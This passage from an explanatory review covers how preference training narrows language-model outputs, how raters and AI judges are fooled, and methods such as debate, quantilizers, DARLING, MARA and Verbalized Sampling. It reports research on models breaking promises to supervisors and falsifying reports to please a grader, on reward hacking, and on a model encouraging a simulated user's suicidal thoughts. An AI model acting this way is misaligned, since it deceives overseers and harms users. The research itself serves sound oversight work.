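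In theory, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief would prevent the increase. But this requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and training might produce answers that exploit that program's errors too.

### Do later training stages side with the grader?

A capable model might also learn what its grader rewards and optimize for that directly. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what users want, optimizing for the grader produces the same behavior as optimizing for users.

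Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model gives more weight to its grader's preferences or to those of users or OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believes about them. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of code while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference carries more weight.

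The style choices were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader's preference more on average, though the increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. The balance between users' and leadership's preferences changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every stated preference.

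The researchers then tested a more serious conflict, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

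This study shows that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. The grader was an automated program, so the results don't show that training on human judgements has the same effect. But if the graders were people who couldn't check its work, such a model might produce whatever it predicts they would approve.

### AI judges with the same blind spots

Developers could replace non-expert raters with AI judges, which know more than most people about most subjects. But an AI judge will miss an error that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of how similar two models' answers to multiple-choice questions are:

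κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that both models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what this chance would be if the models were equally accurate but their errors were unrelated. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracy explains.

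Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and earn higher marks. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama).

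Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given. It then accepts mistakes it would have made itself and rejects correct answers it would not have thought of. These are the same two errors as in the search example.

In a comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Some of these shared errors may be due to mistakes in the answer keys, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. If the trend is real, a panel of leading models catches fewer errors than its size suggests, because its members tend to miss the same ones.

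### Can a model outgrow its raters?

A model trained on imperfect judgements can become more accurate than those judgements. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Goel and colleagues tested it with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the strong models started at 75.1% accuracy, and their weak teachers, which had already learned the tasks from correct labels, reached 79.2%. After learning from these teachers, the strong models reached 82.5%, closing 46% of the gap between their teachers and strong models trained on correct labels, which reached 86.3%. The strong models gained more when their teachers' errors differed from their own.

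Later methods discard labels that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student taught by the very small model GPT-2 closed between 15% and 65% of the gap, depending on the set of questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports results in general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles that are close to those of training on correct labels. Its method predicts which of the teacher's labels are right, but the predictor first has to learn from questions with known answers, so somebody must be able to check at least some related questions.

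The approach is also less reliable when the questions change. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the simple version then often leaves the strong model worse than its teachers. Using several teachers and giving more weight to those that seemed more reliable helped considerably.

Whether any of this helps with non-expert raters depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If raters misjudge a tenth of all answers at random, the correct answer still wins most comparisons, and a capable model can learn the underlying rule. If most raters prefer the familiar search program, the labels consistently favor the wrong rule, and adding more labels only reinforces it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that training on biased weak labels does not generally lead to the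 right answer, even with unlimited data. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

### Helping non-experts to judge

Another approach is to turn a question that raters can't answer into one they can. For the search programs, an AI critic could point out that two positions of 1.5 billion add up to more than a Java int can store. A rater who knows no Java can check that sum and ask for a test on a very long list. Splitting a task into steps can also help if a non-expert can check each step but not the whole.

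*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critics sometimes describe problems that don't exist. A rater could find a false objection to the unfamiliar program as persuasive as a true objection to the familiar one. In a debate, therefore, a second AI system argues the other side, and the judge decides between them.

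*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose which of two statements was true, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side. Some took part in group discussions after the debate. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting. The table shows the share of correct choices.

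| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate and both improvements with voting were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, so the starting figures are not natural error rates. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were more accurate, at 75%, but they made up only 28% of the total.

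Still, 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Judging from the percentages, this group had about 92 people, so debate's true accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 68%. The final gap between debate and a single adviser could also be due to chance. Participants may do better on subjects they know something about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating people with similar backgrounds reached 78.5%.

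In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. When the judges were not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but the accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy did not change significantly for most of the other judges.

These experiments test single judgements, but during training a model has many chances to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without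 the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

The critic could exploit the judge too. Until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, including those the other side had solved correctly. The limit prevented this, but it also left less room for a complicated but valid objection. Assistance may become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate did best when the methods were compared at the same gap in ability.

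### Is the pull toward the typical the real danger?

Training rewards answers that raters accept but can't check, and the pull toward typical answers is one sign of this wider problem. Often the accepted answers are not typical. Raters approved unusually tangled programs from Wen and colleagues' model and, on story questions, answers with invented statistics. Kenton and colleagues' critic won with long objections. A sycophantic model can give opposite answers to two users with opposite misconceptions, which makes its output more varied. None of these studies measured how familiar the approved answers were, so nobody knows how often familiarity persuades raters.

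Making a model's answers less typical would therefore not solve the problem. The correct but unfamiliar search program would appear more often, but so would unfamiliar programs that don't work, and a rater testing them on ten names still couldn't tell which ones worked. Testing on a very long list would correct both of the rater's mistakes without making the model's answers more varied.

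## Can a pull toward typical behaviour make models safer?

Developers narrow a model's outputs partly for safety, training it not to give dangerous instructions or repeat popular falsehoods. A pull toward typical answers could also make a model safer if its harmful answers are unusual. But the pull makes common answers more common even when they are harmful or wrong, like the faulty search program.

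### Easier to test and predict

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time is easier to test. A tester who reads one answer to a question knows what nearly every user who asks it will get. If the model has 100 equally likely answers and one is harmful, the tester has to read about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The drawback is that a model with little variation may give every user the same harmful answer to a question nobody tested.

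Some evidence suggests that keeping a model close to its usual behaviour makes it safer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters. They compared the models' activations (the numbers a network computes while producing text) in these roles with those of the same models acting as ordinary assistants, and used the difference to measure how assistant-like a model is at any moment. Models drifted from their usual character when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable.

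"Normal" here means typical of a trained assistant, not common in ordinary text. An assistant with a consistent character can also give varied answers, just as a good teacher can explain an idea in several ways.

Developers also want to know how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with older OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would hold worked about as well overall, because many of them had hardly changed. So behaviour can be fairly predictable from one version to the next, but the study didn't compare models with narrow and varied outputs, so it doesn't show that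 narrowing is the reason.

### Picking from the top tenth

The best-known theoretical argument for staying near ordinary behaviour is based on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented at a conference in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If the system always takes the highest-scoring action and its score counts only money, it may cause a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely people are to take each action. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

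If q is 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, and all other actions get a probability of zero. No action's probability rises more than tenfold, so neither does the expected harm:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

Suppose people doing some task cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts. In the worst case, all the disastrous actions score in the top tenth, and the quantilizer causes a disaster once in 1,000 attempts. A system that always took the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if that action were disastrous. The quantilizer still scores well, since its average action ranks at the 95th percentile of what people do.

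*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method achieves a higher average score than quantilization for a given cap on how much any action's probability may rise. The argument assumes that people may forget to include some dangers in the score but rarely cause those dangers themselves.

Nobody can rank every possible answer from a language model, and LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But sampling ten answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a similar guarantee. Any given answer is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be from a single sample, because it can be chosen only if it is among the ten.

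The cap limits benefits as well as harms. With q at 0.1, a brilliant answer that people give one time in a million would appear at most one time in 100,000.

The guarantee also weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps that each look harmless, and people take each step a tenth of the time. They would complete the plan by chance once in 100,000 attempts. But if each step also makes up the top-scoring tenth of choices, a quantilizer that picks each step separately from that top tenth will complete the plan every time.

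### What the KL penalty doesn't limit

RLHF also keeps a model near a starting distribution, but the KL penalty limits the average change, not how much any single answer's probability can rise. The table compares a quantilizer with a model changed in only one respect.

| Change from the starting distribution | KL divergence | Largest rise for any answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 times |
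| One answer goes from once in a billion to once in 100 | 0.15 | 10 million times |

The second change has a much smaller KL divergence, but it would be far worse if that one answer were disastrous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) discusses an alternative, chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is 9 for the quantilizer and about 100,000 for the other model.

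Changes this large can happen at the optimum of the RLHF objective. In the earlier example, a brilliant answer rose from one in a million outputs to about half of them. A disastrous answer with a high enough score would rise just as much.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that overestimates become less likely only slowly as they get larger. A model could then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting distribution and being no more useful than before. The two public reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of these models would score very highly. If 1% of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the average reward would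 have risen by only about 0.03, with a large KL divergence of 13.

RLHF also lacks a trusted distribution to start from. Its starting model has learned to imitate people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that imitation is not safe enough. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase. Cohen and colleagues consider current systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, but they found a milder version when they fine-tuned a language model. A quantilizer that used such an imitator as its trusted distribution would have the same weakness.

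Developers can strengthen the KL penalty, but *MONA* (2025) points out that the right strength is hard to judge, especially if overseers can't detect when a model is exploiting errors in its reward.

Preference fine-tuning therefore does not make a model a quantilizer, and the quantilizer's guarantee does not justify mode collapse. A quantilizer keeps the answers in the top tenth in their original proportions, so if that tenth contained hundreds of different jokes, it would still tell varied jokes.

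### When a default becomes an inability

A model might recommend a meat dish by default, but it should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training a model toward one side of a disagreement damages its ability to take the other side when asked. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to defer to a team leader or defend your own view. The questions covered six cultural contrasts, including individualism versus collectivism. They trained a separate copy of each model for each side of each contrast. For testing, they held back all questions about work and family and a third of the rest.

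The table shows Llama 3.1's average results on the held-out questions. The last column shows results after an attempted fix, which trained the model only to recognize which answer fits a described point of view.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Picks either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
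| Recognizes the answers of both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The starting figure is 50% by construction, because the average includes copies trained in both directions. After SFT, the model picked the trained side on almost every question, even when instructed to pick the other side. It did so on work and family questions too, though it had not trained on those topics. In most of these failures, the model also did not recognize which answer the other side would give, so it was not simply refusing.

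The models kept more of their ability to argue for the other side. Dierking and colleagues asked them to do this in their own words, and an AI judge rated the answers on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support for the requested side. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still leaned toward the side they were told to take.

DPO had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 mini. The trained side took over almost completely at every β, but the other losses depended on the KL penalty. The model's ability to recognize and follow both sides stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse, so their values are 0.5 and 20.)

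With RLHF on Llama 3.1, weakening the penalty β from 0.2 to 0.001 raised the share of questions on which the model took the trained side by default from 52% to 92%. Mild disagreement among raters made little difference. At the weakest penalty, the final share was still 93% when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, and it was 70% with a 55–45 split. A strong penalty did not protect the model's ability to argue for the other side in written answers. That ability declined with longer training at every β, and it ended up higher with the weakest penalty than with some much stronger ones.

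Recognition training restored most of what SFT had removed, but it had side effects. Afterwards, one copy chose its trained side by default on only 35% of questions, and another gave usable written answers only 21% of the time. The practice questions also resembled the test questions, which may explain part of the recovery.

Recognition does not fully explain the loss either. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with US political survey questions, SFT reduced the ability to pick either side from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Commercial developers usually train for many goals at once instead of pushing a model toward one side, so these experiments show that this loss can happen but not how large it is in finished assistants.

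### Setting how often each view appears

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop one view from taking over by default. The developer decides how often each perspective should appear, and training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀) − λ × KL(s, t)

Here, s is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, t is the developer's target, and λ is the strength of the new penalty. Dierking and colleagues prove that the best solution differs from ordinary RLHF only in how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, training still favours those with the highest scores.

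Suppose 60% of raters prefer one view, the model starts out expressing both views equally often, and all answers expressing the same view earn the same reward. With β at 0.1, ordinary RLHF would make the model express the majority view 98% of the time. If the target is an even split, the new penalty would lower this to 88% with λ at 0.1 and to 60% with λ at 0.9. At that higher λ, the figure would stay below about 61% no matter how small β became.

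The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses an AI judge to rate each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing views. It then pools the ratings from many questions and compares their distribution with the target. A model can therefore meet the target with one-sided answers, as long as it takes different sides on different questions.

In two preliminary runs, Dierking and colleagues rewarded a small Llama model for taking one side of one contrast and set a target split between the sides of another. In the first run, the model's average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other contrast fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves the model's ability to switch sides. Someone also has to choose the target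 for each contrast. An even split makes sense for whether to defer to a team leader, but not for whether vaccines cause autism.

### What safety requires

The safety argument supports a narrow default at most. If users who state no preference get a predictable answer, testers know what to expect, but that is no reason for a model to lose the ability to recognize or follow another view on request. The DPO result with β at 2 shows that a model can have an almost completely one-sided default and keep most of that ability.

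A pull toward typical behaviour may make a model harder to misuse, because users can't easily talk it out of its default. When Lu and colleagues kept activations in their normal range, the models became better at resisting jailbreaks that assign them a different character. Developers want a model to refuse to help build a weapon, whatever the user says. But a model has to recognize a dangerous request in order to refuse it, and a critic in a debate has to argue against answers it would normally give. Developers may also want a model to lack a few dangerous skills altogether, but that doesn't justify making it misunderstand collectivists.

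Even a model with a very narrow default occasionally behaves atypically. Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the released model produced 35.2. At that rate, a billion responses would include about 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000.

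Ordinary tests can miss rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a billion responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, instead of only checking whether it produced one. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, which lets them forecast failures among up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. Measures of variety can't replace such forecasts, because a model that gives the same safe reply 999,999 times and a dangerous one once would look almost perfectly uniform.

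## Can variety be kept or restored without losing quality?

Developers can try to preserve variety while they train a model, and users can try to restore it through prompts and sampling settings. It is easy to make answers differ if they can be nonsense, but users need a wider range of good answers, ideally including the best ones.

The training methods below variously change the pairs of answers, the reward, the penalty, or what the model writes before its answer. They are meant to produce variety in general, whereas stance-distribution matching sets how often a model expresses each view, and rubric refinement helps a reward distinguish between strong answers.

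### Choosing different pairs

Developers who generate their own training pairs for DPO often take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a batch. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) change only how the pairs are selected. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the rarest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the most common of those scoring near the bottom. The model is then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO, with β set to 0.1.

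A percentage called ρ (rho) sets the range of scores each of the two groups covers. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, answers scoring 7 or higher count as good and those scoring 3 or lower count as bad. When ρ is zero, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if it uses words that few other answers use, or if another language model judges it the most different.

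Lanchantin and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, first asking it to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The untrained version called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. After DPO on freshly sampled answers, the number of different names, cities and jobs averaged 8.5% of the number of valid outputs. With the new way of choosing pairs, it averaged 54.1%, and a reward model scored both sets about equally. That is a difference of 45.6 percentage points, or more than a sixfold increase, though the paper's abstract gives it as 45.6% more diversity.

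Inventing a name is an unusually easy case, because one name is as good as another. In a harder task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, its lists were 74.6% more varied than those of the DPO model, and their reward score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". The new method's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

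The 74.6% increase was in the diversity of lists of words, although the abstract presents it as an increase in story diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues then gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each. The stories based on the more varied lists contained about 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's lists, and scored about 2% lower. Most of the lists' extra variety was therefore lost in the stories, at least by this measure of wording.

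The method also discards some information about quality. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, it may choose a rare answer that scores 7 over a more common one that scores 10. This protects variety among good answers, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer an excellent answer to a good one.

### Putting variety into the reward

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different in meaning. A trained classifier groups the answers in a batch by meaning. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how much that answer differs from the others. Li and colleagues report that this improved both quality and novelty compared with training on quality alone.

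A simplified calculation shows how such a reward works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a batch of ten coffee jokes contains eight copies of the mugging joke, one depresso joke and one unrelated poor joke. The mugging and depresso jokes have a quality of 0.8, and the poor joke has 0.2. The reward multiplies quality by difference, measured here as the share of the other nine jokes that mean something else. Each mugging joke scores 0.8 × 2/9, or about 0.18. The depresso joke scores 0.8, so the model learns to tell it more often, as intended. But the poor joke scores 0.2, slightly more than the good but common mugging joke.

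The classifier is another weak point, because the model may learn to score well on it without producing more varied outputs, as happened when Lee and colleagues rewarded varied approaches in mathematics.

MARA, short for mode anchored reward augmentation, needs no classifier. GX-Chen and colleagues designed it to fix a fault they had found in the usual objective, which never makes a rare answer more common relative to an equally good common one. The developer first sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the answers above it, the method takes the one that the starting model finds most probable, called the anchor z, and gives every good answer y the reward

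new r(y) = r(z) + β × log(p₀(z)/p₀(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

Suppose two equally good answers have starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, and β is 0.1. The more common answer is the anchor and gets no bonus, while the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23. At the optimum, this bonus multiplies the rarer answer's odds relative to the anchor by exp(0.23/0.1), or 10, so the two become equally likely. Under the ordinary objective, the more common answer would stay ten times as likely at any β.

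The change adds two lines of code to a standard training program. In practice, the program picks the anchor from the current batch of answers. If no natural threshold exists, it can count a top percentage of the batch as good.

MARA helps rare answers more than it helps excellent ones. It replaces the original score of every good answer, so a brilliant answer no longer scores higher than a merely good one. Suppose a brilliant answer starts as one in a million outputs and there are 100 good answers. MARA would raise it to about 1% of outputs. But the ordinary objective, with a small β and a reward model that scored it above the other good answers, could raise it to about half.

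The experiments support the theory most clearly where the answers are simple. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick either 1 or 2, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, while many runs with MARA produced both about equally often. On creative questions, the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B were mixed. Ordinary training left it with 3.9 to 4.0 distinct kinds of answer, and two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6. The higher figure is only about two standard errors above the ordinary results. Embedding distance stayed near 0.19, below the 0.22 measured before training. Answers did score higher on a second reward model not used in training.

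GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a program that proposes drug molecules. On two tasks, the program with MARA found about 4% more distinct molecules above a quality threshold and 11–12% more above a stricter one, though some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The molecules did not cover more types of chemical structure overall. The results are better evidence that MARA preserves quality than that it improves diversity, though the researchers claim both on their project page.

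One possible reason is that the formula evens out the probabilities of individual texts, while readers care about variety in ideas. If a model can express "time is a river" in 1,000 good ways and "time is a loom" in ten, giving each of those texts the same probability still produces the river metaphor 99% of the time. The formula could also push the model toward rambling, because every extra token lowers an answer's starting probability and so increases its bonus.

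### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues, who blamed the KL penalty's double role for lost variety, propose giving each role its own weight. The penalty is the difference between two quantities. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives answers that the starting model finds improbable, and entropy is high when the model spreads its probability widely. With separate weights, training maximises

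average reward + α × entropy(p) − β × cross-entropy(p, p₀)

and the best possible distribution becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two jokes that start out equally likely. With both weights at 0.1, the trained model tells the preferred joke 98% of the time. Raising α to 1 while leaving β at 0.1 lowers this to 60%, matching the raters' split. Raising α also shrinks differences in starting probability, so a joke that began ten times as common as an equally good one would end up only 1.3 times as common.

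The same arithmetic limits how much variety a developer can restore. At these settings, a string that started a billion times less probable than another would end up only eight times less probable if both had the same reward. Nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so the reward model would have to score nearly all of them much lower than sensible text. When Xiao and colleagues removed the KL penalty, they ran into this problem and their model produced gibberish. A moderate ratio between the weights is safer but restores less variety.

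Slocum and colleagues report that models trained with their method wrote more varied text, expressed a wider range of viewpoints and solved more hard problems when allowed repeated attempts. The method gives developers a second weight to tune, but it requires no new data and no judge of variety.

### Choosing an idea before the words

The methods so far give the model a reason to vary its answers during preference training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try instead to keep the variety that the base model already had. They think of writing as two choices, first what to say and then how to say it:

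probability of an answer = sum over plans of (probability of the plan × probability of the answer given the plan)

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should change the model's style, so that it writes like a helpful assistant. But the example answers cover a narrow range of subjects and plots, and in ordinary SFT the model learns that range along with the style.

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues put short descriptions in front of documents during pretraining. The description of a passage from a novel, for instance, might list its topic as family relationships and its main action as a departure. During SFT, the model is given a prompt, a description and an answer, but is trained to predict only the answer. The way it chooses descriptions should therefore change little from pretraining. When a user later asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story that fits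 it.

The researchers measured variety by having a language model label each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features, then computing how widely the labels were spread. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. The paper reports that the method lost as little as one-sixth as much variety as SFT did.

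Springer and colleagues also found that training on more examples made ordinary SFT models less varied, while Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples brought models closer to human variety. These findings are consistent if SFT models match the variety of their training examples.

The main drawback is cost, because a developer has to add descriptions to the pretraining data and then pretrain a model on it. This also means the method can't repair an existing model. The experiments stop at SFT, and a later round of preference fine-tuning could still narrow the range of descriptions unless the developer excluded them from that stage too.

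*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) applies a related idea to reasoning. In one version, each training example begins with a marker for the kind of solution it contains. The user can then divide a fixed number of attempts among the markers, so that the attempts don't all use the model's most common method. This works only if the markers correspond to real differences in method.

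### Why raising the temperature is a poor cure

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but many services let them raise its temperature. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely, including those that make no sense.

Suppose a model's most likely next token has a probability of 99%. Ten good alternatives share 0.9%, and 50,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the good alternatives' share rises to about 6%, but the senseless tokens' share rises to about 25%. Each senseless token is still extremely unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they gain the most.

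Errors also accumulate as the text gets longer. If only 1% of tokens are senseless, a text of 200 tokens has a 13% chance of containing none.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in 14 models. They report that recent systems still have narrow defaults. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. To see where the good alternatives were, they stopped a model partway through a text and tried many possible next tokens. The model completed the text from each token, and an AI judge decided whether the result was acceptable.

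Good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the model's ranking. The usual safeguards, such as min-p, discard tokens whose probability falls below some cut-off, so they throw away many good alternatives if the cut-off is strict and let in many bad ones if it is loose. Larger models did only slightly better.

In one test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to remove bad tokens from just the first two steps of each text. The average embedding distance was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The figures varied widely between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the gain suggests that the model retains some good alternatives that ordinary sampling can't separate from the bad ones.

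Even ranking every good token above every bad one would not be enough to preserve both variety and quality. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealised model that ranks tokens this way and gives each token a fixed fraction of the probability of the one ranked just above it. If the temperature is low enough to avoid nearly all errors, the model effectively uses at most about (1/2)^m of the good answers available, where m is the number of places in the text with more than one good continuation. With ten such places, that is less than 0.1%.

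Slocum and colleagues' formula also amounts to raising a temperature, but it applies to the probabilities of whole answers. A reward model can give a low score to a complete answer that makes no sense, whereas ordinary temperature changes the probabilities of each token before there is a complete answer to judge.

### Asking for several answers at once

A simpler approach is to change the request. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, the user adds an instruction such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the original request for a coffee joke. The researchers argue that a narrowed model tends to give the most typical reply to either request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for one, but a range of jokes when the user asks for five with probabilities.

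When researchers repeatedly asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name one US state, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When it instead wrote down probabilities for all 50 states, their averages over ten tries were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The model could therefore describe a spread of answers that it did not produce when asked for one.

Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing with 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows average variety, measured by embedding distance, and average quality, rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both on scales up to 100.

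| Request | Poems: variety, quality | Stories: variety, quality | Jokes: variety, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4, 61.9 | 22.2, 59.3 | 30.0, 84.0 |
| List of five | 18.3, 61.2 | 29.6, 56.9 | 58.8, 82.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9, 61.0 | 34.7, 56.5 | 62.5, 82.8 |

Verbalized Sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, with a small loss of quality. People who compared pairs of texts also judged its answers to be more different from each other. But a plain request for five answers (middle row) produced 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes, and asking for probabilities added the rest.

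Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones below a certain probability, such as 1%.

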